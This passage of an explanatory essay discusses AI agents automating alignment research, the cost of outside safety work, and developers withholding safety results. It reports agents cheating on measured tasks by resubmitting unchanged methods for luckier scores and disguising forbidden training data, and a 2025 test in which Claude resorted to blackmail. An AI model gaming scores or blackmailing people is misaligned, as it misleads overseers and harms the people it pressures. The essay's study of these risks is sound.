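The agents depended heavily on outside research. Benchmarks such as HarmBench for jailbreaks and MASK for deception had authors from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and one of the three jailbreak attacks added a string of characters, as Carnegie Mellon's attack did. About power-seeking, 95% of the agents' methods used preference training, mostly DPO. When the researchers removed the survey of published work from one experiment on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. That was a single run, but it suggests that agents could make it much easier for a developer to notice outside papers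 and try them out, so a professor's idea might reach a company even if nobody there had spoken to her.

Outsiders can afford to run a search like this. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five of them would cost about $960 for the full 48 hours, plus GPU rental. By comparison, eight hours of one human researcher's time cost $1,200. The code is public, and the target models are small and open. But an academic also needs an agent as good as the developer's, so any gap between public and internal models would affect the quality of her results.

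She could not repeat the study's final experiment at all. In it, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unreleased early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early model scored 65% on alignment with only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. The score covered only the ten faults the agent was trying to fix. Still, the experiment tested the data directly on a production-grade model, which is the step outsiders find hardest.

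The agents' success depended on having something to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers neither people nor AI can easily judge. Even agents that weren't trying to deceive anyone could then produce a convincing body of research that repeats the same hidden errors, and the developer would wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. Outside researchers could check this work independently, but they may miss the same errors if they rely on the same agents.

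Agents may also cheat when a problem has a measurable score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Some agents tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the methods the study reported as best came from cheating, but the researchers warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

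If agents take over the search for fixes, outsiders may contribute more by finding faults nobody has measured and building good tests for them. Developers have also adopted Apollo's tests more readily than its other work.

### What developers keep to themselves

Outside research would be more useful if researchers knew what developers had already tried. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that authors had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former staff said DeepMind was particularly wary of work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. This policy could easily delay safety research, although it wasn't specific to that field.

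A company that publishes bad news about its own product can attract negative coverage that it would have avoided by keeping quiet. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test, and many news articles treated this as a fault unique to Claude. Similar tests later produced the same behaviour in other companies' models.

Safety knowledge can also be a competitive advantage. Sandhaus and colleagues found in *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) that this was partly why makers of self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data. If corporate customers will pay more for a reliable model, AI developers have a similar incentive to withhold what they know, at least about the everyday failures that customers notice.

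When developers keep results private, a university group may spend a year on a method that a company has already found useless. Some duplication is worthwhile, because an independent team may catch a mistake or show that a result holds for other models. But outsiders can't choose which experiments to repeat if they don't know which ones a company has done.

Secrecy also hides whether outside research has any effect. DPO's use in Llama 3 is public only because Meta described the model's training in detail. Another developer could be using a university's safety method in every model it sells without the university or the work's funders ever finding out.

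Developers can share some results privately with each other. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, but the full text of the agreement isn't public. Private sharing could spread a safety method between companies without helping attackers, though an academic working on the same problem wouldn't hear about it unless one of the companies told her.
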